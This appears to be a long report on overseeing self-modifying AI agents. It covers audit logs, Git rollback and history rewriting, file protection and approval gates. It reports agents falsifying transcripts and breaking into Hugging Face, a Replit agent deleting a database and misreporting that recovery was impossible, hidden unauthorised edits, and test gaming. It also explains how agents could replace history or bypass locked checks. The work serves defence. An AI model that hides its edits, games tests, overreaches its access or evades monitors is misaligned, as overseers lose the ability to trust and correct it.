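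The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the secret codes that counted as correct answers. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could apparently have passed by submitting the codes. Instead, they spent days working on ways to deceive a nonexistent scorer. This included trying to falsify their transcripts, and their search for information about the scorer led to the break-in at Hugging Face.

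Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they examined, or about 7%. The share among all the tens of thousands of OpenAI agents could be much lower, because the investigators received these transcripts for containing signs of the message board or of the intrusion. The 7% is also a share of transcripts, not of recorded activity. A single transcript often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the falsified parts that the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

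The number of affected transcripts is probably somewhat higher than 96, since the automated search missed at least one case the investigators already knew about. They also can't rule out more skilful falsification that left no trace. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed clear interest in tampering with their records. In all the cases the investigators saw, the stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer, with no mention of deceiving people.

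A hash chain over the transcripts would not have exposed the falsified results, because the results were already false when they were recorded. Keeping the transcripts outside the sandboxes did help protect them from being edited or deleted. Some agents found log files inside their own containers that they could edit or delete, but recognised that the authoritative record was elsewhere. A few deleted the local files anyway. The investigators found no case of an agent removing past entries from the authoritative transcripts, but they can't rule it out.

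OpenAI says its models did try to manipulate their records, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues, however, report altered outputs in the transcripts they received from OpenAI. The company may mean different logs or different attempts, but it doesn't explain which. Wijk and colleagues published their report before seeing OpenAI's, so they couldn't address the discrepancy.

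### Gaps in the record

Most of the transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because of technical resets. To estimate how much, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the transcripts included a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could make this estimate only because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. The estimate covers only activity that left a message on the board, and agents had also exchanged files elsewhere.

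Agents could have altered the board before OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July, because by 19 July they had gained administrator access to the cluster of machines it ran on. Wijk and colleagues think agents probably did not change it in any important way, since the attempts they saw had failed and there was little to gain. If someone had saved a hash of the board on another system on 13 July, the investigators could have checked for changes after that date instead of estimating how likely they were.

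Hugging Face also had to combine records from different places. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The company recovered some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine the agents had taken over, then matched them with its own platform logs.

These records led to different explanations of the attack. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test, and OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues, who had the agents' chains of thought, concluded that learning how the scorer worked was probably the more important motive, because many agents were already convinced that their tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI gave the simpler explanation even though it had the same chains of thought.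 Investigators can therefore interpret an agent's stated reasons differently, but without a record of them they could hardly have known about the imaginary scorer.

### Using AI to read the logs

Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

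Some of the errors the investigators caught were serious. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent-looking description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

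Another reason for caution is that about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators saw no specific sign that the model lied in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Using another developer's model for part of the reading would have reduced this risk, but not the risk of ordinary mistakes.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that safety filters on leading commercial models blocked the company's requests to analyze its attack logs because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights are public, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. An operator who plans to have AI read the logs should therefore test beforehand whether the chosen model will accept them. Each additional instance of an agent also adds to the amount of log data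 to read.

The investigation had limits that closer reading of the logs could not have removed. OpenAI set the period that the investigators could cover, which ended on 13 July, before the agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators could not run the unreleased research model that drove about 95% of the attacking agents. They had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note a removal, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions.

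### Recording, detecting and stopping

A log prevents harm only if a person or a program recognises from its entries that something is wrong, and someone with the power to stop the agent then does so. Events in the months around the attack show how much time can pass between these steps. The dates below come from OpenAI's report, except those for Hugging Face's own response.

| Date in 2026 | What was visible | What people did |
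|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team noticed, but the behaviour continued |
| 27 June | An alert about a scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and their message board, and on-call staff decided not to stop the run |
| 5 July | An alert after agent traffic had brought down Artifactory | Responders found that agents had administrator access, and took the server offline |
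| 7 July | No new alert | OpenAI resumed the evaluations |
| 13 July | Signs of an intrusion at Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off the agents' access |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual account activity at OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and discovered the connection to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the May and June events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The June alert is the clearest case, because responders correctly identified the agents and even the message board two weeks before agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI does not explain why the staff let the run continue. One likely reason is that network scans look normal in a test of hacking ability. An agent with permission to edit itself presents a similar difficulty, because its log will be full of permitted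 changes.

Stopping the June run might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI replaced the Artifactory server on 6 July, which erased the old messages, and agents in new runs set up another message board two days later. Waiting to restart the tests until someone understood why agents were communicating might have helped more. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know how significant the communication was.

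Hugging Face had the opposite problem, because it could detect the attack but could not stop the agents. Its monitoring uses language models to sort security signals, and a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that thousands of failed attempts had hidden the few successful ones, and concludes that people can't see enough of what agents do. That fairly describes Hugging Face's situation, but OpenAI could see a good deal and did not act on it.

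Hugging Face could only repair its own systems and revoke the stolen credentials. It did not know which model was behind the attack when it published its disclosure on 16 July. OpenAI could have ended the evaluation at any time, but it did not connect the evaluation to the attack until 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. It made the connection after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

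A person would have had time to intervene on the day of the attack. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the agents first read files from a Hugging Face server at about 04:40 on 11 July and first ran their own commands there at about 16:00. OpenAI estimates that the agents then needed almost 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of servers. But 11 July was a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

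OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of agents' chains of thought and actions to more of its training and testing, and now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

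The company made that estimate about an attack it had already studied. A faster alert would have helped little if staff had responded as they did on 27 June. The rule about pausing may therefore matter more than the monitoring, because it changes what happens when nobody is sure. But pausing will also interrupt some harmless work, and staff who see many false alarms may become quicker to dismiss alerts.

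OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers an alert. This mechanism has to run where the agents can't interfere with it, which is hard to ensure. Axios reports that the agents that broke into OpenAI's own systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. They apparently did not disable the tool, since one of its alerts on 19 July led to the discovery of the break-in. But because the agents had those credentials, OpenAI could no longer assume that its monitoring was independent of them.

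According to the Automaton's README, the human creator has full rights to audit every change, but the listed safeguards don't include an alert or require anyone to respond to one. A legal duty to keep logs would not add either. If the agent removes a spending check at night and starts a child agent with its own wallet, the creator may not see the log entry until the next morning. The entry may be complete and accurate, but the child will already be running on another machine.

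## Git version control and rollback

An audit log may show that an agent edited its spending check, but an operator also needs the earlier files to see which lines changed and restore the old ones. Git is the usual way to keep those files. The Automaton keeps its Git versions in its own home directory, where the agent's commands can probably access them.

### How Git stores a history

Git saves the state of a set of files as a commit, which it builds from smaller objects. According to Git's documentation, a blob stores the contents of one file, and a tree lists the files in a directory with the ID of each file's blob. A commit contains the ID of the top-level tree, the ID of the commit before it (its parent), the author's name, the time and a message.

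Each ID is a hash of the object's type and contents, so two files with the same contents have the same ID, and Git stores those contents only once. If an agent changes 2 files in a folder of 1,000, the new commit needs 2 new blobs and reuses the other 998. To show which lines changed, Git compares a commit's files with its parent's rather than storing a list of changes.

A commit's ID depends on its parent's ID, so the commits form a hash chain in which changing an old commit would change the ID of every later one.

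A branch is a name that points to one commit. Each time the agent commits to a branch named main, Git moves main to the new commit. To list the history, Git starts at that commit and follows each commit's parents back. A commit that can't be reached this way from any name is missing from the list, and Git may eventually delete it.

Suppose an agent's folder contains its main loop, its prompt file and a check that limits its spending to $50 a day. The agent makes three changes, and main now points to D:

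| Commit | Parent | Change |
|---|---|---|
| A | none | Original files |
| B | A | Adds a tool for searching the web |
| C | B | Raises the daily limit from $50 to $500 |
| D | C | Shortens the prompt file |

### Finding and undoing a bad change

Comparing commit C with commit B shows that 500 has replaced 50, even if the agent's message for C was "tidy up settings". The program that makes a commit supplies the message, the author's name and the time, so an operator shouldn't rely on any of them. The files are better evidence, provided people can read them. Conway Research says the Automaton keeps its state in an SQLite database, and Git normally reports only that a database file has changed, without showing what changed in it.

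If the operator knows only that something went wrong during the last 1,000 commits, reading every difference would take too long. Git's manual describes a faster way to find the faulty commit, the bisect command. The operator names a version that worked and one that doesn't, and Git picks a version in the middle to test. The result shows which half contains the fault, and Git repeats the process on that half. Because each test halves the number of candidates, ten tests are enough to narrow 1,000 commits to one. A script can run the tests without anyone watching.

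Bisecting works only if the test can tell good versions from bad ones and the fault, once it appears, stays. The first condition is hard to meet with agents. A faulty version may still ask for approval in nine runs out of ten, so a single run can make it look good and send the search into the wrong half. Running each version 20 times makes this less likely, but the ten steps then take 200 runs. The manual also recommends keeping the test script outside the repository. Otherwise the script may change along with the versions under test, and an agent that edits its own code could edit the script too.

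No single commit causes a fault that builds up gradually. In the earlier example of the shop's support agent, a search for the first version that lets through more than 10% of impostors would find the third edit. Undoing only that edit would reduce the share to 5%, which is still five times the original figure.

An operator who has found the bad change can revert it or reset the branch. Reverting C creates a new commit, E, which sets the limit back to $50 and keeps the shorter prompt from D. Resetting main to B restores all the files as they were at B. This also undoes the shorter prompt and removes C and D from main's history. Reverting is better if anyone may want to investigate, because it keeps a record of the mistake, but it can take manual work if later commits changed the same lines.

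The operator should stop the agent before either step and restart it afterwards so that the restored code takes effect. Undoing the edit may not remove what prompted it. If the agent's memory file contains the note "the $50 limit keeps blocking paid jobs" and the operator reverts only commit C, the agent may well raise the limit again the next day. Git also cannot restore a file that nobody committed.

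### Replacing the history

Git never changes an existing commit, but anyone who can write to the repository can build new commits and point the branch to the new history. The new main could start with a version of A in which the limit was already $500, followed by matching versions of B and D. All the IDs would be different, but each commit would contain its parent's correct ID, and someone who opened the repository for the first time would find nothing wrong.

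Git keeps a local list, the reflog, of the commits each branch has pointed to. The reflog is good for recovering commits after an accident, but it offers little protection against an agent that can write to the repository, because it is stored there too. Its entries also expire, and Git doesn't send them to other machines.

Programmers often rewrite Git history for harmless reasons, such as tidying up a proposed change before others look at it. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) compared successive archived copies of 111 million public repositories. In 1.22 million of them, or 1.1%, commits from an earlier copy were missing from a later one. The true share is probably higher, because the comparison could miss commits that were added and removed between two archive visits.

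*Was It Never Collected, or Rewritten Away?* (2026) uses a different method and counts far more cases, with 166.7 million force pushes in 19.9 million repositories. A force push replaces a branch on a server with a version that doesn't continue from it. The paper infers these from breaks in a public record of GitHub activity, and gaps in that record can look like force pushes, so some may be false positives. Even so, an alarm for every replaced history would go off constantly on branches where people prepare their work. The alarm would be more useful on a branch that exists only to record an agent's changes to itself, because there is rarely a good reason to replace history there.

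To notice that a repository's history has been replaced, someone needs a copy or a commit ID from before the replacement. Rapaport and colleagues point out that a fresh download contains only the new history. A commit ID that the operator saved earlier works like the saved hash of an audit log. If main's history still includes that commit, nothing up to it has changed.

Rolling back to an earlier commit doesn't help with a change that Git never recorded. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reports that an early version of the model edited files without permission and then kept the edits out of the Git history. Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, early versions took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. It has seen no clear case in the final version, but warns that the rate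 may be higher in other kinds of use.

The figure covers only the concealment attempts that Anthropic found, whether or not they involved Git. At 0.001%, or one in 100,000, an operator whose agents had a million interactions a day would have about ten such attempts a day. To find edits that bypassed Git, the operator has to compare the files the agent is running with those in the latest commit, using a program the agent can't change.

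### Remote copies, protected branches and signed commits

The simplest remedy for replaced history is a second copy of the repository on a machine where the agent can't write. If the agent pushes its commits to a server using a password that also allows force pushes, it can replace the history there too. Having the operator's machine fetch the commits is safer because the agent then needs no password for that machine.

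The operator's machine must also keep the old commits when the agent's branch changes. A mirror that always matches the original would soon contain only the new history. Software Heritage, the archive that Rapaport and colleagues used, keeps earlier states of a repository even after its owner has replaced them.

A hosting service lets people and programs change a protected branch only under certain conditions. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that a protection rule blocks force pushes and deletion by default. An agent can then add commits to the branch but can't remove the ones it has already pushed. The owner can also require review before a change is merged. GitHub's servers apply these rules, so the agent can't remove them by editing its harness.

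By default, branch protection rules don't apply to administrators, so an agent that uses its owner's credentials may be exempt. The owner can extend the rules to administrators, but an agent with administrator rights may be able to change them. The agent therefore needs its own account with fewer rights. GitHub's free plan offers branch protection only for public repositories, so an operator who wants to keep an agent's memory and prompts private needs a paid plan.

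Branch protection doesn't prevent people from moving or deleting tags, the labels that mark particular versions. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2026) found 32 packages in the software collection Nixpkgs that referred to altered tags, and confirmed build errors in 7 of those packages. An operator who tags the last good version of an agent should therefore also record its commit ID somewhere else.

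Signed commits help to establish who approved a change. A valid signature shows that someone with a particular private key signed the commit's files, parent and message. But an agent that signs its own commits needs access to a key, which it can also use to sign a replacement history. Signing is more useful if a person or a separate program holds the key and signs only changes that have passed a check.

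The signature on a commit doesn't cover the branch that points to it. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) explains how someone with access to a repository can point a branch back to an older commit. An agent with that access could restore a version from before the operator added a safety check, and every signature would still be valid. The paper describes a signed log of branch positions, proposed by other researchers, as an improvement.

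A hosting service's "verified" label is weaker evidence than a signature the operator checks independently. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) warns that GitHub can still show this label after an attacker who controls the server has tampered with a change. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) shows that the same signed content can exist under more than one valid commit ID. Blocking a bad commit by its ID may therefore not keep it out, but anyone who checks for a known good ID is still protected.

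### What a rollback leaves in place

Restoring an agent's files affects what it does next, but the effects of its earlier actions remain. Suppose that the agent did the following before the operator reverted commit C:

| What the agent did | Situation after the revert | What might still help |
|---|---|---|
| Paid $300 for advertising | The money is gone | A refund from the recipient |
| Emailed 200 customers a wrong price | The customers have the email | A correction |
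| Deleted old orders from a database | The orders are still missing | A separate backup |
| Published the key to a payment account | The key still works, and strangers may have it | Replacing the key |
| Started a child | The child is still running | Stopping it on its own machine |

How much the operator can recover depends partly on choices made before anything went wrong. A card company can sometimes reverse a payment, but the Automaton pays with stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar), which the sender usually can't get back unless the recipient returns them. An operator can also delay some effects, for instance by holding outgoing emails for an hour or keeping deleted records for 30 days, so that mistakes are still easy to undo during that time.

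People often rewrite their Git history after leaking a key, but this doesn't make the key safe. Rapaport and colleagues found that people had removed files with names suggesting keys, passwords or other secrets from the histories of about 75,000 repositories, but the files were still archived. They recommend replacing every exposed key and note that this leaves little reason to rewrite the history. Rewriting it could also remove evidence of how an agent published the key.

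A rollback can also bring back old problems. It undoes any security fixes made since the restored commit, and if the operator has replaced a key since then, the agent may try to use the old one and fail.

Anthropic advised outside users of Mythos Preview not to deploy it where reckless actions could lead to harms that are hard to reverse, even though it considered the final version greatly improved.

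### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was using the AI agent of Replit, a browser-based service for building software. The agent had instructions to change nothing during a code freeze, but according to Tom's Hardware, it deleted a live company database with thousands of entries.

A Git repository of the program's code would not normally have contained those entries. In documentation quoted by The Stack, Replit promised that rolling back to an earlier Replit checkpoint would also undo database changes. But the agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. Lemkin then reported, in a post reproduced by LatestLY, that the rollback had worked.

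Press accounts differ on how the data was recovered. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, and SFist (2025) reports that Replit confirmed a restoration from backup. Both agree that the deletion was reversible, contrary to what the agent said. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. An operator can avoid depending on the agent's answer by practising a restoration on a test copy beforehand.

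A rollback like Replit's discards every change made after the checkpoint, which could include new entries from customers. According to the documentation, it also removes the context of the conversation with the agent. Anyone who wants to find out why the agent deleted the data should therefore save the conversation first, as Lemkin did.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced better rollback, a mode in which the agent can only plan, and automatic separation of the development database from the live one. The separation is probably the most useful of these changes, because an agent with access only to a development database can't delete the live one, even if it ignores its instructions.

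### A child on the old commit

A child can keep a fault that the operator has already removed from its parent. Suppose the agent with the spending limit starts a child after commit C and gives it a copy of the repository:

| Event | Parent's daily limit | Child's daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| The parent makes commit C | $500 | no child yet |
| The parent starts the child from C | $500 | $500 |
| The child adds a tool in a new commit, F | $500 | $500 |
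| The operator reverts C in the parent | $50 | $500 |

The revert adds a commit to the parent's repository and moves its main branch to that commit. The child has a separate repository, where main still points to F, whose parent commit is C. Git doesn't copy the revert to the child automatically, so someone, or the child's own program, has to fetch the new commit and merge it.

For the Automaton, Conway Research mentions an inbox for messages between parent and child, but no mechanism for correcting the child's files. The parent could send an instruction to lower the limit, but the child's model might not follow it.

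The README also doesn't specify whether a child starts with its parent's modified files or a fresh download of the public code. With a fresh download, the child wouldn't inherit the $500 limit, but it would lack any repairs the parent had made to itself. If the child started with the parent's files, the operator would have to find and gain access to the child's machine, revert C there, and then do the same for any children it had started.

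## Protected files and approval before a change takes effect

Protecting a file is meant to prevent bad changes, whereas reverting a commit repairs an agent's files afterward. How well protection works depends on whether an instruction to the model, a check in the harness, or the machine's operating system blocks the write.

### Three places for a write ban

Suppose an operator wants to keep an agent from changing constitution.md, a file of rules. The easiest way is to add "never edit constitution.md" to the prompt. The model will usually not request such an edit, but nothing blocks the edit if it does. Replit's agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing. If the prompt is in a file the agent can edit, the agent can also delete the instruction.

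A check in the harness is more reliable. When the model requests a write, ordinary code compares the file's path with a list of protected files and returns an error if the path is on it, whatever reasons the model gives. But the check covers only the requests that pass through it. The Automaton has one tool for writing files and another for running commands, which can also write to files, so a check on the first tool alone would miss edits made with the second. A check that only compares names can also miss links. On Linux, if notes.md is a link to constitution.md, the check would allow an edit to notes.md that changes the constitution.

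The Automaton's README doesn't explain which of these tools its ban on changing protected files covers. OpenClaw's *Secure file operations* calls the software's path checks a "library guardrail" and warns that they are not a sandbox, because permissions on the host machine still determine how much damage is possible. Someone also has to keep the list of protected items up to date. According to a security advisory on GitHub, OpenClaw's developers maintained such a list by hand, and as the software gained new settings, some sensitive ones were left off the list, so the model could change them.

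After an agent edits files, Evolver, the program for self-modifying agents mentioned earlier, compares the list of changed files with ten protected folders, including the one with Evolver's own source code, and twelve protected files. If it finds a match, it rejects the whole round of changes and rolls the files back. Until then, the forbidden version is on the disk, and any program that reads the file will load it. The rollback never deletes files inside protected folders, because the developers wanted to avoid deleting any backups there. If the agent adds a new file to Evolver's source folder, the check therefore rejects the round but the new file stays.

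The protected list and the rollback code are both in solidify.js, which is itself protected. The operator can switch on an option that allows edits to Evolver's protected source code if they count as repairs. Evolver then logs a warning and still runs its validation commands, but the agent can change the code that protects everything else. The developers advise against using this option in production.

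The operating system can block a write no matter which tool or program attempts it. Every file on Linux has an owner and a set of permissions, and every program runs under a user account. If only the administrator may write to constitution.md, an agent running under an ordinary account gets an error whether it tries its file tool, a shell command or a program it wrote itself. The folder needs protection as well, because an account that can write to a folder can usually delete a read-only file there and replace it with a new one of the same name. An agent with administrator rights can bypass both protections.

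NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw agents in a sandbox, offers this kind of lock, but the operator has to switch it on. According to NVIDIA's *Security Best Practices*, the agent can write to its configuration folder by default so that it can install skills and manage its own settings. NVIDIA warns that an agent could use this access to redirect its model calls to an attacker's server. The "shields up" command transfers the files to the administrator's account and makes them read-only.

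NemoClaw's hash check depends on the same command. The sandbox comes with a SHA-256 hash of the main configuration file, but by default the agent's account owns the hash file, so the agent could change both the configuration and the hash. Until the operator locks both files, NemoClaw also starts even if the hash doesn't match the configuration. After they are locked, it starts only if the two match.

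By contrast, NVIDIA's marketing page *What's the safest way to run a self-evolving AI coding agent* (2026) lists an "immutable, hash-verified" configuration folder among the controls an agent can't modify, and cites *Security Best Practices*. The two pages may describe different versions of the software, but an operator who read only the marketing page could mistakenly leave the folder open to changes.

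A preview edition of NVIDIA's *Understand Filesystem Controls* describes a more thorough lock. It replaces each protected file with a fresh copy, so that a program that already had the file open can't keep writing to it. The system can also save hashes of the locked files on the host, outside the sandbox. But the lock covers the folders for memory, skills, scheduled tasks and the agent's workspace, which removes most of the ways OpenClaw normally lets the agent modify itself. An operator who wants a self-improving agent has to decide which of these folders to leave writable. NVIDIA recommends locking the configuration of always-on assistants that handle sensitive work, and considers the writable default appropriate for development.

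| Where the ban is | What happens when the agent tries to write | How the ban can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model usually doesn't request the write | The model ignores the instruction, or an edit removes it |
| Check in the harness | The tool returns an error, or the harness undoes the edit | The agent uses a tool without the check, or edits the check |
| Operating system or host | The system refuses the write | The agent has administrator rights, or nobody has switched on the lock |

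### How behaviour can change while a file stays the same

A constitution affects an agent only if the harness puts it into the model's input and the model acts on it. Suppose nobody can alter the Automaton's law against deceiving people. The agent might still become more deceptive after any of these changes elsewhere:

- The agent edits the code that assembles the prompt, and the new code cuts off long prompts before the constitution.
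- It adds a sentence to SOUL.md claiming that advertising copy doesn't count as deception.
- It switches to a cheaper model that follows the law less consistently.
- It builds a tool that writes and sends messages through a second model, which never receives the constitution.

A hash of the constitution would match in all four cases. Similarly, in the misevolution study, notes in an agent's memory cut its refusals of harmful coding requests by almost half while the model stayed the same.

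Stefan Dragos Nitu's *Claude Refused to Let My Self-Evolving AI Edit Its Own Files* shows how agents can work around files they don't edit. It describes a pair of agents that had extended their own code over about 200 accepted rounds of changes. At some point, reading certain files began to trigger a reminder telling the model to refuse to improve the code. Nitu traced the reminder's text to the software kit that connected the agents to Claude. The reminder was only an instruction, since the files had no special permissions, but the agents followed it and treated the files as locked. They eventually treated more than 15 files this way.

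The agents kept adding features by writing new modules next to the locked ones. One locked module had a bug that produced notifications titled "Infinityd since last check-in" instead of showing a number of days. An agent wrote a second program that corrected the finished notifications, so the user no longer saw the bug's effects, but the bug remained in the locked module. The agents also learned to call functions in locked files without reading the files, because reading them triggered the reminder.

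The only evidence is a blog post that ends with a note that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote it, and nobody has independently checked the account. But building around a locked file takes no special ability, and although it was useful here, it could also defeat a safeguard. If the locked file contains a spending check, an agent can leave the file untouched and write a new payment tool that never calls the check. Nitu later installed a newer version of the kit without the reminder, but the agents' prompt and notes still contained the rule to build around locked files.

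A file can also be protected from only one program. Evolver's list of protected files includes SOUL.md and MEMORY.md, which OpenClaw agents normally write themselves. Evolver rejects any round of its own changes that touches these files, but the agent can still edit them with OpenClaw's ordinary tools.

The Automaton's SOUL.md might work in a similar way. The agent writes this file, and the README's examples of protected files don't include it, so the simplest explanation is that it isn't protected. If the program's full list includes it, the ban could apply only to the general editing tool, while a special tool for self-descriptions still writes to the file. This arrangement would be a safeguard if the special tool limited what the agent could write, for instance by rejecting text that contradicts the constitution. Otherwise, the agent could use the special tool to write the same sentence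 about advertising.

### Testing a change before keeping it

New files can change an agent as much as edits to old ones, so an operator also needs to test what a change does. With an approval gate, the agent proposes a change, and a program outside the agent tests it and then accepts or rejects it. The agent must not be able to alter the tests, the program that runs them or the stored results.

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built such a gate for rules that agents write for themselves in plain language. The model and its weights stay the same. A scoring service rates each turn of the agent's work from 0 to 1. If the scores drop sharply or stay low for ten turns, and a closer check confirms a failure, the agent receives a notice and writes a rule to prevent the failure from recurring.

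To test the rule, the gate replays up to three stored sessions with the same kind of failure. It also replays up to two protected cases, which are sessions in which something had worked. If Δ is the new score minus the old one, the gate accepts the rule only if both of these conditions hold:

- Δ ≥ 0.05 on the measure the rule should improve, in at least one failed session;
- Δ > −0.05 on every measure in every replayed session.

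For example, a rule might raise a failed session's score for completing the task from 0.30 to 0.60 but lower a protected session's score for correct results from 0.90 to 0.65. The gate would reject this rule even though it fixed the problem the agent was trying to solve.

The researchers tested the gate in 16 runs, using four models and three families of benchmarks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate accepted 1,244 and rejected 1,062. Replay decided 803 of these cases, accepting 420 rules and rejecting 383. Of those 383, 172 had not improved their target, and 211 had improved it but made something else worse. A gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted all 211, about a quarter of the rules that replay decided. The true share is probably higher, because two protected cases can't reveal every side effect.

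When replay isn't possible, the gate lets the agent use the rule in its next three sessions and counts how often the failure recurs. This was the case on the command-line benchmark, where replay would have meant rebuilding the task's whole environment for each test. If there is no earlier record, the gate counts the failure as having happened every time before, so one session without the failure is enough to accept the rule. This trial includes no protected cases. The other 824 accepted rules, about two-thirds of the total, were accepted this way, and the gate rejected no rules on the command-line benchmark.

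A rule also has to be in force during the trial sessions, so the gate decides only whether to keep a change that has already taken effect. This matters little for a rule about searching a calendar. But if the rule allowed larger payments, the agent could spend the money before the trial ended.

Average scores were higher with the harness than without it in all 16 comparisons, but the difference was statistically significant in only two. In the largest test, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The agents without the harness wrote no rules at all, so the comparisons don't show how much the gate contributed. Tayebati and colleagues note that they didn't run the test that would show this, in which agents keep all their rules without a gate.

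Rules that each passed the gate can still cause harm together. With one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, the harness raised scores on app-based tasks by 0.017 in the first quarter of the run but lowered them by 0.016 in the last quarter, as the average number of active rules grew from 13 to 70. The researchers suspect that the rules conflicted or distracted the model, but they can't tell which from their data.

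The harness's second check for this problem replays stored failures with all the rules active. But it responds only when an individual case drops by at least 0.05, and the decline was smaller and spread over many tasks. An operator could look for such a decline by regularly comparing the current agent with a much older version on fresh tasks.

The gate made runs between 1.7 and 7 times as long, mainly because the agent had to wait for the scores after each turn. The gate is also designed for a cooperative agent. Tayebati and colleagues do not defend against one that stores new behaviour somewhere the gate doesn't check, such as in a new module.

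### When the tests are wrong

Language models often score such tests, and they can make mistakes. During development of the Self-Healing Harness, 14% of a sample of the scoring models' explanations cited the agent's use of the harness's own tools as a fault. The researchers largely fixed this with clearer instructions. Such errors are more harmful in a loop that keeps rewriting itself to score better, because the loop can start to exploit them.

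Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, gives an extreme example in which a system was revising the prompt of a model that rates code. The system replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The model then stopped producing ratings, so the surrounding program filled in 3 out of 5 for every item. Because human ratings were usually close to 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system selected the placeholder prompt as the best version. A person found the mistake during an audit.

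A test's answer key can also be wrong. In one of Wahi's contract-review systems, the agent had no control over the test, but a data error had marked a contract without required tax clauses as acceptable. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses and lost points for it. The system then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised its score but made it worse at reviewing contracts.

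In response, Wahi built a gate in which a language model can object to a change but can't override a rejection by ordinary code. A proposed prompt passes through the following stages:

1. Code limits the number of edits and examples, searches for text that would tell the agent to read files or run commands, and checks that the output format is unchanged.
2. A language model judges whether the change makes sense and would work on new cases.
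3. The system applies the change, runs the tests again and undoes the change if the pass rate falls.

Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals over about 50 rounds of improvement. Six changes passed the first two stages but lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The language model had approved all six, which suggests that reading a change is a poor way to predict its effect. In three other cases, the code detected instructions to read files or run commands, and in two it detected too many examples.

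The last two cases are a cheating incident and the empty prompt. Wahi counts the empty prompt as an automatic rejection but also reports that only a human audit caught it, so the true number of automatic rejections is probably lower than 13.

In the cheating incident, agents found the expected answers in files from earlier test runs and scored 100% on 47 cases, compared with 68.1% without access to those files. A faulty test case exposed them. It expected the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest agent would do, but the cheating agents did. Wahi now recommends adding an impossible case to each set of tests on purpose, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. An agent that recognised the case could still fail it deliberately.

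These results come from a single developer's systems, all running on one family of models, and outsiders can't reproduce them because the software isn't public. Most of the test sets had fewer than 20 cases. The gate also allows up to three attempts at a change, and the model that drafts it retains earlier objections. Wahi acknowledges that a third attempt may be more persuasive to the second-stage language model without being a better change.

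Most of the tokens an approval gate uses go to testing. In one run with 100 cases, the models used about 15,000 tokens to diagnose the problem, draft the change and review it, while the tests used about 45 million. Developers who want to reduce token use will therefore be tempted to run fewer tests, which makes side effects easier to miss.

### Review by a person

A human reviewer can notice problems that nobody wrote a test for, such as an empty scoring guide. Protected branches can enforce this review, as long as the agent runs only the approved code.

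The main drawback of requiring approval is the time it takes. In Tayebati and colleagues' experiments, agents proposed an average of 144 rules per run. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each rule would need 12 hours for one run. An agent that finds a fault at 2 a.m. may also have to wait until 9 a.m. to use its repair.

A reviewer who reads quickly will miss more harmful changes. Some are hard to recognise even with more time, such as the tidy-looking edit that removed node 114's markers, so the reviewer should see test results along with the changed lines.

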